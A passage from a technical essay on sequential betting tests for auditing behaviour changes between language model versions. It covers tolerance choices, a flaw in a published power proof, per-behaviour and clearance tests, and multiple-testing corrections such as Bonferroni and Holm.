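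Richter and colleagues leave the choice of ε open for a vector. Each recipe can still be calculated, since the auditor can measure the joint distance for the same reference change, but the resulting tolerance may be unsuitable for some of the behaviours. A higher temperature may damage translations much more than it affects toxicity. Most of the joint distance then comes from translation, but the test would accept the same distance if it came from toxicity. Worked examples of translation show the problem more clearly, because they provide no information about how many more refusals would be acceptable. A tolerance based on a model retrained to refuse less would be large enough to cover that model's own loss of refusals, which an auditor of safety presumably wants to detect. Sampling settings seem the least bad choice of the three, since they at least affect every behaviour and nobody regards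 a change in them as a new model.

### An estimate that keeps rising

The distance is a maximum over all permitted functions, so nobody can compute it exactly from samples. Richter and colleagues train the betting network as they would in a test and look at how well it bets on fresh scores. For a batch of b pairs they multiply the b betting factors and take the b-th root, which gives the geometric mean of the factors. They do this once with a network trained on a single batch and once with a network trained on nearly all the data that the test may use, and average the two results. (The formula as printed also divides by exp(ε), with the ε that it is supposed to help choose, and comes out near 1 for two identical models. To get figures like 0.0038 one has to leave out the division and subtract 1.)

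They average an early network and a late one because a network trained on a very large sample would detect more of the difference between the reference models than the betting network can in the first few hundred prompts of a real test. The resulting ε would be too large for the test to have much power during those early prompts, where an auditor hopes to save money.

Richter and colleagues compared Llama3 with versions they had deliberately made toxic. For the two later versions, the estimate kept rising as they added data, up to the entire RealToxicityPrompts collection. They suggest that the network may have been too small to capture all the differences. But the estimate from a network that is too small would normally level off at too low a value, so a steady rise looks more like a sign that the network was still learning.

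In practice, ε depends on how much data is used to estimate it. An auditor who measures her reference change on 20,000 prompts may get a larger tolerance than a colleague who measures the same change on 2,000. With a score vector, the network has more combinations to learn, so its estimate will probably fall further below the true distance. The proof that S is an e-value holds for any ε, but these estimation errors affect whether ε represents the change she had in mind.

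### A gap in the proof of power

Richter and colleagues also claim that the tolerance test has power one, meaning that it will eventually raise an alarm for any change with a distance above ε. They base this on a proposition that the distance exceeds ε exactly when some bet in the class has a positive expected log growth after the division by exp(ε). Only one direction of the proposition holds. Since log(1 + x) is never more than x, the best growth rate before the division is at most the distance, so a growth rate above ε implies a distance above ε. An example that is not in the paper shows that a distance above ε does not always imply a growth rate above ε.

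Return to the model whose refusals rise from 30 to 40 per cent, with q = 0.4, and suppose that the two models' answers to a prompt are independent. In 28 per cent of pairs only the current model refuses, and in 18 per cent only the baseline model does. If the bettor stakes a share x of her wealth on the current model refusing more, her log wealth grows on average by

0.28 × ln(1 + x) + 0.18 × ln(1 − x)

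The best stake is x = 0.10/0.46, or about 0.22, which gives a growth rate of 0.011. The distance of 0.08 is four times the auditor's tolerance of 0.02. But each pair subtracts 0.02 from the bettor's log wealth and adds at most 0.011 on average, so she loses her money in the long run.

The proof of the proposition relies on Pandeva and colleagues' result for the exact test, which covers only a threshold of zero. With that threshold, a bettor can come out ahead by making her stake small enough, because halving it halves her expected profit but cuts the loss from fluctuations to about a quarter. A fixed charge of ε per round breaks this argument, because she pays all of it however little she stakes, and a very small stake no longer earns enough to cover it.

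At ε = 0.02, a refusal rate above 32.5 per cent is beyond the tolerance, but the best bettor's wealth starts to grow only when the rate reaches about 43.7 per cent. Between these rates, the null hypothesis is false, but the test may fail to reject it even with unlimited prompts.

The theorem about the practical test assumes that training eventually finds a bet with enough growth for every change beyond ε. When the tolerance is positive, some of these changes have no such bet, so the theorem is true as stated but doesn't apply. The exact test and the bound on false alarms are unaffected. Richter and colleagues state the same theorem in the version published at ICLR 2025, and there seems to be no published correction.

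The width of the gap depends on how the two models' answers to the same prompt are related. Suppose the current model refuses everything the baseline model refused, plus another 10 per cent of prompts. The distance is still 0.08, but the bettor never loses a bet. Her log wealth can grow by 0.1 × ln 1.8, or 0.059, per pair, and at ε = 0.02 she reaches the threshold in about 77 pairs. Sending both models the same prompts therefore narrows the gap but does not close it. The bettor also never loses in the example of linked refusals and insults, and even there a tolerance between 0.106 and 0.144 is above the growth rate but below the distance.

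### Charging for the tolerance by the size of the stake

A different bet avoids the problem. Let the bettor choose a stake λ between 0 and 1 before each round, along with φ, and use the factor

1 + λ(φ(b) − φ(b′) − ε)

The factor's expected value is at most 1 + λ(D − ε), which is at most 1 when D is at most ε. The factor also stays positive as long as 2q + ε is below 1; with q = 0.4 and ε = 0.02, it never falls below 0.18. It is therefore a valid bet against the same null hypothesis, for a vector as well as for a single score.

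Shekhar and Ramdas's exact test has the same form without the ε. It allows a negative stake λ, but the test with a tolerance cannot, because a bettor with a negative λ would make money from two models that differ by less than ε.

The toll is now λε, so it shrinks with the stake λ. If the distance is above ε, some φ has an expected profit above ε, and with a small enough λ the profit left after the toll outweighs the effect of fluctuations. A bet with positive growth therefore always exists, as the original proposition required. For the same φ, choosing λ = 1/(1 + ε) gives the factor (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/(1 + ε), which is at least as large as the one that Richter and colleagues use.

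When refusals rise from 30 to 40 per cent, the best λ is about 0.21, the growth rate is 0.006, and the bettor reaches 20 in about 480 pairs. The table gives the same calculation for other changes, with independent answers and ε = 0.02 throughout. The last two columns show how many pairs a bettor needs at her average pace if she already knows the best bet.

| Current refusal rate | Distance | Best growth without tolerance | Pairs, dividing by exp(ε) | Pairs, staking λ |
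|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.04 | 0.003 | wealth shrinks | about 4,200 |
| 40% | 0.08 | 0.011 | wealth shrinks | about 480 |
| 45% | 0.12 | 0.024 | about 780 | about 180 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.041 | about 140 | about 95 |

The second bet is faster even where the first one works. In practice the bettor would have to learn λ as well as φ, which reduces this advantage somewhat. Pandeva and colleagues suggest setting λ in the exact test with the online Newton step, a standard rule that adjusts a stake after every round. This rule could probably work here too, but Richter and colleagues did not try this kind of bet.

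### Why the experiments could not reveal the gap

The estimator described above takes the geometric mean of the betting factors. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so with batches of about a hundred pairs the estimator measures the growth rate of the bettor's wealth rather than the distance. If refusals rise from 30 to 40 per cent, the estimate would tend towards 0.011, although the distance is 0.08.

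An auditor who relied on this estimate would believe that the change had a distance of 0.011. If the test then detected nothing at ε = 0.02, she would wrongly conclude that it had correctly tolerated a small change. Richter and colleagues estimated distances in this way and compared them with detection rates at different tolerances. Power fell as ε approached the estimated distance, as expected from their theory. But this would have happened anyway, because the estimated distance and the tolerance at which power fell were both close to growth rates.

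If ε comes from the growth rate of a reference change, the test has power to detect whether the current model gives a bettor faster growth than the reference change did. However, the guarantee against false alarms still holds only when the true distance is at most ε. Suppose the auditor accepts the rise from 30 to 40 per cent, obtains ε = 0.011 from it, and then tests a model that has changed in exactly this way. The growth and the toll cancel, so the bettor's log wealth wanders with no trend. By a rough calculation, a bettor who knew the best bet from the start would reach a wealth of 20 within 1,000 pairs in about half of all runs. A bettor who still had to learn would get there less often, but the 5 per cent limit on false alarms would not apply, because the true distance of 0.08 is far outside the null hypothesis.

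To use the guarantee as it stands, she would have to estimate the distance itself. She could train φ to maximise the plain difference in averages, with no logarithm, and then measure that difference on prompts held out of training. On average this estimate can't exceed the true distance, because no φ gives a larger difference than the best one, so her tolerance would tend to be too strict. In the refusal example, estimating a distance of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,900 pairs, several times what the test itself needs at ε = 0.02 when the bettor stakes λ.

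## A separate tolerance for each behaviour

A small rise in compliance with dangerous requests can matter more than a large change in style. A developer might not mind if the current model puts many more of its answers into bulleted lists, but might refuse to release it if it helps with two more dangerous requests in every hundred. A global tolerance cannot express this preference because it sets one limit for the whole score vector, so the developer needs a separate limit for each behaviour.

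Let D_j be the neural net distance between the two models' distributions of score j, computed with betting functions that take only that score as input. The auditor chooses a *per-behaviour tolerance* ε_j for each of the d behaviours and so has d null hypotheses:

H_j: D_j ≤ ε_j, for j = 1, …, d

Richter and colleagues say that their test does not allow separate tolerances. It has one betting function φ, one wealth and one deduction for the tolerance, so the auditor cannot tolerate larger changes in one behaviour than in another. As an "ad-hoc solution", they propose running several tests in parallel on the same data and correcting for the number of tests. Each behaviour then has its own betting function φ_j and its own wealth. Every pair of answers serves all d tests, so the extra tests require more training but not more answers.

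Separate tests also remove two difficulties of the global tolerance. The tests can use different prompts, so the auditor can apply the translation limit to translation prompts alone, and the share of other prompts no longer affects how much change the limit permits. She can also base each tolerance on a reference change that suits the behaviour, such as different sampling settings for toxicity and better prompting for translation.

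### Changes that only one design detects

Suppose an auditor is choosing between a global tolerance of 0.05 and separate limits of 0.20 for the use of lists and 0.01 for every other behaviour. All the behaviours are yes/no and q is 0.4, so the distance for one behaviour is 0.8 times the change in its rate. A rate can therefore change by up to 1.25 percentage points under the limit of 0.01 and by up to 25 points under the limit of 0.20. In each row of the table, nothing else about the model changes, and in the last two rows the changed behaviour is independent of the others.

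| Change | Joint distance | Global tolerance of 0.05 | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and insults start to occur together, at unchanged rates | 0.144 | Exceeded | All met |
| Compliance with dangerous requests rises from 2% to 5.75% | 0.03 | Met | Exceeded |
| Use of lists rises from 40% to 50% | 0.08 | Exceeded | All met |

Separate tests cannot find the change in the link between refusals and insults described earlier, because no single behaviour shows it. They can find the rise in compliance, which the global test treats as acceptable even though the current model helps with nearly three times as many dangerous requests. The distance of 0.03 is three times the limit for that behaviour.

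An auditor who suspects a link between two behaviours, such as refusing and insulting, can add the pair to the separate tests as a behaviour of its own, with a score of 1 if an answer does both. Ten behaviours have 45 such pairs, so she would have to decide which ones matter. To guard against links she has not thought of, she can also run the joint test, with its own tolerance.

When the limits are strict, the auditor should use the bet whose charge depends on the stake. If the two models' answers to the same request are independent, this bet detects the rise in compliance after about 680 pairs at α = 0.05. A bettor who instead divided each factor by exp(0.01) would slowly lose money.

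### Limits on harmful changes

A limit on distance also applies to improvements, so the auditor could get an alarm because compliance with dangerous requests had fallen from 2 per cent to zero. The distance would be 0.016, above the limit of 0.01.

She can avoid this by limiting only the rise in the mean score. The null hypothesis becomes

E[b′_j] − E[b_j] ≤ δ_j

where b_j and b′_j are the baseline and current models' scores for behaviour j, and δ_j is the largest rise she accepts. The bettor multiplies her wealth by

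1 + λ(b′_j − b_j − δ_j)

with a stake λ of at least 0 and below 1/(1 + δ_j), which keeps the factor positive. If the mean has risen by no more than δ_j, the factor's expected value is at most 1, so the usual bound on false alarms holds. The auditor has no network to train and needs to learn only how much to stake. She can also state the limit in ordinary units, for example "at most 1.25 more compliant answers per hundred dangerous requests".

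Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use a limit of this kind to monitor models whose input data change after deployment. They measure harm by the model's *risk*, or expected loss, such as the share of images it classifies wrongly. Their null hypothesis is that the risk on the new data exceeds the risk on the original data by no more than a tolerance. They treat a data shift of any size as benign if the risk stays within this limit.

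Their method first estimates the original risk from a fixed-size sample and puts an upper confidence bound on it. As new data arrive, it updates a lower bound on the new risk. This bound comes from a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability, so the user can check it as often as she likes. She raises the alarm when the lower bound on the new risk exceeds the upper bound on the original risk plus the tolerance. If each bound has an error probability of α/2, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

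Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean pictures of handwritten digits and distorted the test pictures in several ways. They tolerated an increase of 10 percentage points in the error rate and ran the procedure 50 times for each distortion. Only moving the digit within the picture was consistently harmful, although it arguably looked mildest to a human eye. In a second experiment, they added three strengths of fog to photographs. The classifier gave a set of candidate labels for each photograph, and they tolerated a fall of 5 percentage points in how often the set contained the correct label. Only the thickest fog consistently broke this limit. A test for any change in the pictures could correctly have raised an alarm for every distortion.

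In an audit of a language model, the prompts stay the same and the model changes, but the same calculation works if the behaviour score is used as the loss. The auditor could score the baseline model once and not need it again, which is useful if the developer has withdrawn it. However, she would no longer compare the models prompt by prompt, and testing the current model for longer would not reduce the uncertainty about the baseline. In one simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, with 1,000 original examples, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimate, twice the 1.25 points allowed for compliance. The bound would be tighter for a rare behaviour, whose scores vary less, but an auditor with such a strict limit would still want a large baseline sample.

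Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe two other forms of limit. An absolute limit raises an alarm when, for example, accuracy falls below 80 per cent, whatever the baseline. A relative limit allows the risk to grow by a certain proportion of its baseline value. With a relative limit of 50 per cent, a compliance rate of 2 per cent could rise to 3 per cent, while a rate of 0.2 per cent could rise only to 0.3 per cent. A relative limit may suit rare behaviours better than a fixed number of percentage points.

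Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, apply the same distinction between harmful and benign shifts to changes that begin partway through a stream of data. The expected delay before their method raises an alarm shrinks as the increase in risk grows.

*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) likewise recommends tests that can accept excessive caution in forecasts and reject only overconfidence, which is the dangerous kind of error. A robot near a cliff that overestimates the uncertainty in its position keeps further from the edge than necessary, but one that underestimates it may drive off.

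This reasoning works only if a behaviour has a safe direction. A model that refuses more often is better at handling dangerous requests but worse at handling ordinary questions, so the auditor should score refusals separately on the two kinds of prompt, limiting how far they may fall on dangerous requests and how far they may rise on ordinary questions.

Mean toxicity could also stay the same if the share of extremely toxic answers rose from 0.1 to 1 per cent while the other answers became slightly milder. An auditor who worries about the extreme answers can score each answer 1 if its toxicity is above 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and limit the mean of that score. If she does not want to choose a threshold, she can keep the neural net distance but allow only betting functions that never increase as toxicity rises. These functions make no profit if the current model is less toxic at every threshold,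 but they can still detect an increase in extremely toxic answers. Richter and colleagues did not test this restriction.

### Raising an alarm and clearing a model

Answering yes to "Has any behaviour moved too far?" requires evidence that at least one has, whereas answering yes to "Are all behaviours within their limits?" requires evidence that every one is.

The auditor's null hypothesis is that all the behaviours are within their limits. She raises the alarm if at least one of the d tests rejects, so each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Valentin calculates that ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level produce at least one false rejection about 40 per cent of the time, so the auditor needs a correction for multiple testing.

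To show that all d behaviours are within their limits, a tester starts from the null hypothesis that at least one is beyond its limit. She tests each behaviour separately and clears the model only if she can reject, for every behaviour, the hypothesis that it is beyond its limit. Each test can run at the full level α, without a correction for multiple testing.

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved this for a buyer who has to decide whether a product meets several standards. His example is upholstery fabric, for which an American standard set nine requirements. For instance, the fabric had to withstand a 50-pound pull and 15,000 cycles of abrasion, and pass a flammability test. The buyer tests each requirement at level α and accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine tests.

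To prove this, suppose the fabric fails at least one requirement, say the one for tear strength. The buyer can accept it by mistake only if it passes the test for tear strength, which happens with probability at most α. The other eight tests cannot make a mistaken acceptance more likely. This holds however the nine measurements are related. Berger points out that a realistic joint model of them would be very difficult to build, because some are continuous, some are counts and some are probably correlated. Behaviour scores are also a mixture of continuous measurements and counts.

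Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*. The auditor can also run it by betting, with one bet per behaviour against the hypothesis that the behaviour is beyond its limit. The auditor clears the model once the wealth in every bet has reached 1/α at some time. If a behaviour is beyond its limit, the probability that the wealth in its bet ever reaches 1/α is at most α, whatever happens in the other bets. The bets may therefore reach the threshold at different times.

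Berger also shows that, for typical one-sided standards, the bound cannot be lowered, because the probability of a wrong acceptance comes close to α when the product just misses one standard and easily meets all the others. If two independent behaviours were both just beyond their limits, an auditor testing each at α = 0.05 would have at most a 0.0025 probability of wrongly clearing the model. Under stricter conditions, a result by Erich Lehmann implies that Berger's rule is the most powerful of all rules that never turn an acceptance into a rejection when the measurements improve.

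A developer who checks every minor update will mostly want to know whether any behaviour has changed by more than its tolerance, because each false alarm takes up her time. A regulator deciding whether an updated model keeps its certificate is more concerned about approving a bad model. Berger calls the probability of this mistake the consumer's risk, and only the clearance test limits it.

### Why the absence of an alarm does not clear a model

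As with the exact test, the absence of an alarm may only mean that the auditor has collected too few answers. In the example where compliance rises to 5.75 per cent, the rise is three times the permitted amount, but the bettor's wealth after 200 pairs would be only about 2.4 if it grew at its average rate.

To clear the model on this behaviour, the auditor needs a bet that earns money when the rise in compliance is *below* the limit. She can reverse the sign of the bet on the mean:

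1 + λ(δ_j − (b′_j − b_j))

If the mean has risen by δ_j or more, the expected value of this factor is at most 1. The stake λ must now be below 1/(1 − δ_j). Suppose that compliance has stayed at 2 per cent, the limit is a rise of 1.25 percentage points and the two models' answers are independent. A bettor who knows the best stake then needs about 1,570 pairs for her wealth to reach 20. Even if both models complied with the same requests, she would need about 240.

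The limit δ_j has to be positive, because no finite number of answers can prove that a behaviour has not changed at all. If δ_j were zero, an auditor could still raise alarms but could never conclude that a model is within the limit.

The result is undecided until she has enough evidence for either conclusion. She can check this with a confidence sequence for the rise in the mean. If the whole interval lies above the limit, she raises the alarm, and if it lies below, she can clear that behaviour. After a few hundred prompts, the interval for compliance might run from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 2. This contains the limit of 1.25, so she needs more prompts.

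It is much harder to prove that a neural net distance is small, because the auditor would have to show that no permitted φ has a difference in means above ε_j. Even if her trained network gives a difference of 0.004 on new prompts, a better-trained one might give 0.02.

She could instead use a bound on the sampling error that holds for every function in the class at once. But such a bound gets wider as the class becomes more flexible, and for neural networks it is often too wide to be useful. A mean doesn't have this problem because the only function to check is the score itself.

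Simple scores are an exception. With a yes/no score, the auditor can bound the distance by showing that the rate has neither risen nor fallen too far. For toxicity, she could divide the scores into three bands and allow only functions that are constant within each band. The largest difference then comes from one of six functions, each equal to q on one or two bands and −q on the rest. She has to show that all six differences are within the limit, and by Berger's argument she can test each at level α. These tests don't detect changes within a band.

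### Guardrails in product experiments

Companies that test product changes on their users ask the same two questions about many outcomes at once. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule that Spotify uses. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the new or old version of a product and compares the two groups' behaviour. A *success metric* is an outcome that the change should improve, and a *guardrail metric* is one that must not worsen by more than a set margin. For example, if a change is meant to make people listen to more music, the guardrail might be the time they spend on podcasts, which the extra music could reduce.

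Spotify's rule is to recommend releasing a change only if the data show that every guardrail is within its margin. Because this is a clearance test, Schultzberg and colleagues do not correct α for the number of guardrails. They do correct the power, because each additional guardrail gives a harmless change another chance to fail. If ten independent guardrails each have an 80 per cent chance of passing when nothing has deteriorated, the chance that all ten pass is 0.8¹⁰, or less than 11 per cent.

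Dividing the permitted 20 per cent chance of failure equally among the guardrails keeps the overall chance of success at 80 per cent or more. With ten guardrails, each test needs a power of 98 per cent. By a standard calculation at α = 0.05, that takes about 2.2 times as much data as a power of 80 per cent.

In their simulations with five independent guardrail metrics, none of them actually affected, all five passed in only 33 per cent of runs without the correction and in 88 per cent with it. When the metrics were almost perfectly correlated, all five passed in about 77 per cent of runs even without the correction.

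An auditor who tests sequentially does not have to set the power in advance, but additional behaviours can still make the test longer. She can clear the model only when the slowest of the d bets has reached its threshold, and she may run out of prompts before she can clear an unchanged model. A single behaviour with a strict limit or very variable scores can delay the decision.

Spotify also tests every success and guardrail metric for deterioration of any size, and does not recommend release if it finds any. A metric can pass its guardrail and fail this test if it has deteriorated by less than the margin. Schultzberg and colleagues regard the extra test as protection against margins that are too wide. The equivalent in an audit would be a one-sided test with zero tolerance, run alongside the clearance test. With enough prompts, this test would detect a rise in compliance from 2 to 3 per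 cent even though the limit permits it.

For some metrics, such as the share of users whose app crashes, Spotify may run only the test for deterioration. The experimenter then needs no margin, but the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the metric is unharmed. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the practice as a compromise that still catches large deteriorations. They also report that experimenters hesitate to make some metrics guardrails because the required sample would be too large. If those metrics still influence the decision, leaving them out of the formal test leaves the risk of a mistake uncontrolled. An auditor may be tempted to leave out rare, dangerous behaviours for the same reason, because clearing them takes the most prompts.

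### The designs compared

The first three designs in the table raise alarms. In the last, a rejection of the null hypothesis clears the model.

| Design | What it can detect or establish | What it misses | What the auditor must choose | What a rejection means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global tolerance for the score vector | Any change in the joint distribution beyond ε, including new links between behaviours | A serious change in one behaviour if the joint distance stays within ε | One ε, and prompts on which all behaviours can appear | Something about the vector has changed by more than ε |
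| Separate limits on distances | A change in the distribution of any one score beyond ε_j | Changes only in how behaviours occur together | d tolerances and a correction for multiple tests | Behaviour j has changed too much, for better or worse |
| Separate one-sided limits on means | A harmful rise in any mean score beyond δ_j | New links between behaviours, and changes that leave the means the same | d margins, a harmful direction for each score and a correction for multiple tests | The mean score for behaviour j has risen too much |
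| Clearance test on means | That every mean score is within its limit | New links between behaviours, and changes that leave the means the same | d positive margins and enough prompts for the slowest test, but no correction of α | No mean score has risen beyond its limit |

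## False alarms in parallel tests and the Bonferroni correction

How strictly an auditor should correct for running d tests in parallel depends on the consequences of a false alarm, meaning an alarm about a behaviour that is within its limit. If a single alarm blocks a release, even one false alarm is a serious mistake, but she can tolerate a few if an alarm only prompts a closer look.

### Which error rate to limit

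The *familywise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of alarms that are false, counted as zero if there are no alarms. An auditor can also limit the expected number of false alarms.

These rates can differ widely. If one of 20 alarms is false, the share of false alarms is only 5 per cent, even though a false alarm has certainly occurred. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) use this example in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, a review of how particle physicists correct for searching in many places. They recommend the FDR for the early stages of an analysis, where tests pick out candidates and later work can deal with the false ones, and the FWER for a final claim of discovery.

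If any alarm stops a release, the developer needs to know the FWER, the probability that an acceptable model will set off at least one alarm. Richter and colleagues suggest using their test as a screening tool, to decide where a full evaluation is worth running. A false alarm then leads to one unnecessary evaluation, and controlling the FDR limits the share of evaluations that are unnecessary. A team that can run only a fixed number of evaluations may prefer to limit the expected number of false alarms.

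Limiting the FDR is more lenient than limiting the FWER only when some behaviours have changed. If none has, every alarm is false, so the share of false alarms is 1 whenever there is an alarm, and the FDR equals the FWER. A developer can exploit this leniency by adding tests for behaviours known to have changed. Suppose they have retrained a model to give shorter answers and add ten measures of length to the tests. All ten raise correct alarms, so one false alarm about dangerous requests makes the share of false alarms 1/11 instead of 1. Dangerous behaviours should therefore have their own group of tests, with a limit on that group's FWER.

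That limit should hold whichever behaviours have changed. Hartog and Lei (2025), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, call this strong control. Weak control covers only the case in which every null hypothesis is true. Fine-tuning nearly always changes something, if only the style of the answers, so weak control would do little to prevent false alarms about the behaviours that stayed the same.

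### How the risk grows with the number of behaviours

When nothing has changed, d independent tests at the 5 per cent level have an FWER of 1 − 0.95^d. This is the earlier formula for repeated looks at entirely new data.

| Behaviours | FWER if the tests are independent | FWER possible under other dependence | Expected number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 5–25% | 0.25 |
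| 10 | 40% | 5–50% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 5–100% | 1 |

Tests on the same answers are seldom independent. An insulting answer usually scores high on toxicity too, so if the current model happens to produce a few more insults than usual, the bets on both behaviours make money. False alarms therefore tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one is lower than if the tests were independent. If all ten tests use copies of the same score, they raise either ten false alarms or none, and the FWER is 5 per cent.

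Dependence can also raise the FWER above its value for independent tests. Suppose an auditor limits both the rise in refusals and the rise in compliance on the same prompts. When refusals are high by chance, compliance is low, so false alarms from the two tests rarely coincide, and the probability of at least one is closer to 10 per cent than to the 9.75 per cent for independent tests. If false alarms never coincided, ten tests would have an FWER of 50 per cent.

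The expected number of false alarms does not depend on how the tests are related. Ten tests, each at the 5 per cent level, produce 0.5 false alarms on average, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

### Many looks and many behaviours

By Ville's inequality, the threshold of 20 already allows for repeated looks at one behaviour. But an auditor who tests ten behaviours has ten wealths, each with its own chance of reaching 20.

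The highest of the ten wealths is not an e-process. The ten bettors start with 10 units between them, and their expected total stays at 10 when nothing has changed. If their lucky runs never coincide, the highest wealth can have an expected value close to 10, but an e-process may have an expected value of at most 1. Grosso and colleagues make the same distinction for physics, where an excess of events can appear at many possible masses and at many moments as data accumulate. E-values remove the need to correct for testing at many moments, but not for testing many masses.

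Pandeva and colleagues write that their test controls the type-I error "without the need for multiple testing correction". This holds in the case they describe, where one bettor bets against one null hypothesis and the auditor checks the wealth after every batch. It also holds for the joint test of a score vector, which has a single wealth. It does not hold for ten parallel tests, where using a threshold of 20 for each test could give an FWER of up to 50 per cent.

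### What else counts as a test

The number of tests also grows with the number of prompt sets, classifiers and model versions. If an auditor tries three sets of prompts and scores each of ten behaviours with two classifiers, she has 60 wealths. If she does this for 50 versions of the model in a year, she has 3,000.

Retraining φ or extending an inconclusive test doesn't increase the number of tests, as long as the wealth carries over. But if she starts again from a wealth of 1 with a different network or random seed, and raises an alarm when either run reaches the threshold, she has run two tests.

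She then has to decide which tests to correct for together. Grosso and colleagues describe the same problem at a physics laboratory. A graduate student might correct for the range of masses in a single analysis, the head of a search programme for all its analyses, and the spokesperson for everything the experiment has published. The same excess becomes less significant with each wider correction. Physicists usually correct for the single analysis, and Grosso and colleagues ask them to state which range they used.

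Physicists can leave the wider searches uncorrected partly because their threshold for a discovery is so strict. At five standard deviations, the probability of a chance excess is about 1 in 3.5 million. The physicist Arthur Rosenfeld argued for roughly this threshold in 1968. He estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential "bumps" a year and should therefore expect several excesses of four standard deviations by chance. An auditor who works at 5 per cent cannot omit the correction on the same grounds.

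All the tests that could block a release form a natural group. If the auditor holds the FWER of each group at 5 per cent and tests 50 acceptable versions in a year, she should know in advance to expect up to 2.5 of them to set off a false alarm, which she might accept.

Physicists have also tested their own judgement with a program called GAME, which hid a physicist's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones that contained no new particle. The first physicist to use it picked out two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed the rest, including his own. An auditor could likewise hide the comparison of the baseline model with the current model among comparisons of the baseline with itself, and see which ones her colleagues find alarming.

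### The Bonferroni correction

Richter and colleagues suggest correcting for parallel tests by running each of the d tests at level α/d. With ten behaviours and α = 0.05, each test may have a false-alarm probability of at most 0.005.

The proof needs only the *union bound*, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Suppose m of the d behaviours are within their limits. Only these can cause a false alarm, and each does so with probability at most α/d. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore at most m × α/d, which is at most α because m cannot exceed d.

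The union bound holds however the events depend on each other, so the auditor does not need to know how the scores are related. The proof covers every combination of changed and unchanged behaviours, so the correction provides strong control. The sum in the proof also bounds the expected number of false alarms, so that number is at most α too.

In terms of betting, a test at level α/d raises an alarm when its wealth reaches d/α. With α = 0.05 and ten behaviours, the threshold rises from 20 to 200. If behaviour j is within its limit, the probability that its wealth ever reaches 200 is at most 1/200. The probability of any false alarm across the ten tests is therefore at most 10/200, or 5 per cent, even if the auditor checks the results after every prompt.

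### The cost in prompts

A threshold ten times as high takes fewer than ten times as many prompts to reach, because the bettor's wealth grows exponentially once a behaviour has changed and she has learned to exploit the change. At a growth rate of g per pair, she needs about log(d/α)/g pairs to reach d/α, compared with log(1/α)/g for a single test. The ratio, log(d/α)/log(1/α), does not depend on g.

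The last column of the table applies this ratio to the earlier example, in which a single test took about 680 pairs to detect a rise in compliance with dangerous requests from 2 to 5.75 per cent.

| Tests | Threshold at α = 0.05 | Pairs relative to one test | Pairs to detect the rise in compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 680 |
| 10 | 200 | 1.77 | 1,200 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.00 | 1,360 |
| 60 | 1,200 | 2.37 | 1,610 |
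| 100 | 2,000 | 2.54 | 1,730 |
| 3,000 | 60,000 | 3.67 | 2,500 |

Going from one test to ten requires about 520 more pairs, and so does going from ten to a hundred. In both cases the bettor has to increase her wealth another tenfold, which takes the same number of pairs whether she starts from 20 or from 200.

The correction similarly increases the sample size that a conventional test needs. With 80 per cent power, a two-sided test of a normally distributed mean needs a sample about 1.70 times as large when it is one of ten tests as when it is the only one.

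In practice the ratio is a little lower than in the table, because the time φ needs to learn the change does not depend on the threshold. But an auditor with only 1,000 pairs would probably detect the rise in compliance if it were the only behaviour tested, and would probably miss it if it were one of ten.

### Larger shares for more serious behaviours

Under the union bound, the auditor can also give each behaviour a different level α_j, provided that the levels add up to at most α and she fixes them before seeing any scores. The test for behaviour j then raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α_j. Statisticians call this the *weighted Bonferroni* correction.

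Suppose the tester gives compliance with dangerous requests a level of 0.03 and divides the remaining 0.02 equally among nine other behaviours. The threshold for compliance falls from 200 to about 33, and the test detects the same rise after about 800 pairs instead of 1,200. The other thresholds rise from 200 to 450, but those tests need only about 15 per cent more pairs, because the number of pairs needed grows with the logarithm of the threshold.

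### Šidák's correction

If the tests are independent and each has a false-alarm probability of a, the FWER is exactly 1 − (1 − a)^d. Setting this equal to α gives *Šidák's correction*, a = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/d). For ten tests it allows a level of 0.00512 instead of Bonferroni's 0.005, so the threshold is about 195 instead of 200. This would save the auditor less than half a per cent of her prompts, and it assumes that the tests are independent, which is false when they score the same answers.

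### Holm's method

Holm's method, published in 1979, raises at least as many alarms as Bonferroni's and needs no further assumptions. The auditor ranks the behaviours from the strongest evidence to the weakest. She compares the strongest evidence with the Bonferroni threshold d/α, the next with (d − 1)/α, and so on. She raises an alarm for each behaviour that reaches its threshold and stops at the first that falls short.

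Here is an invented example with five behaviours, at α = 0.05.

| Behaviour | Wealth | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Compliance with dangerous requests | 85 | 100 | 80 |
| Insults | 45 | 100 | 60 |
| Refusals | 12 | 100 | no comparison |
| Translation | 0.3 | 100 | no comparison |

Bonferroni's method raises an alarm only for toxicity, while Holm's also raises one for compliance. The value for insults is below 60, so Holm's method stops there.

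The auditor can continue testing, however. *A Rejection Principle for Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses* (Bartroff and Song, 2013) describes a sequential version that Bartroff and Lai published in 2010. After each alarm, the threshold falls for all the behaviours still under test, and the auditor collects more data. If the wealth for insults reaches 60 after another hundred pairs, she raises a third alarm, and the threshold for refusals and translation falls to 40.

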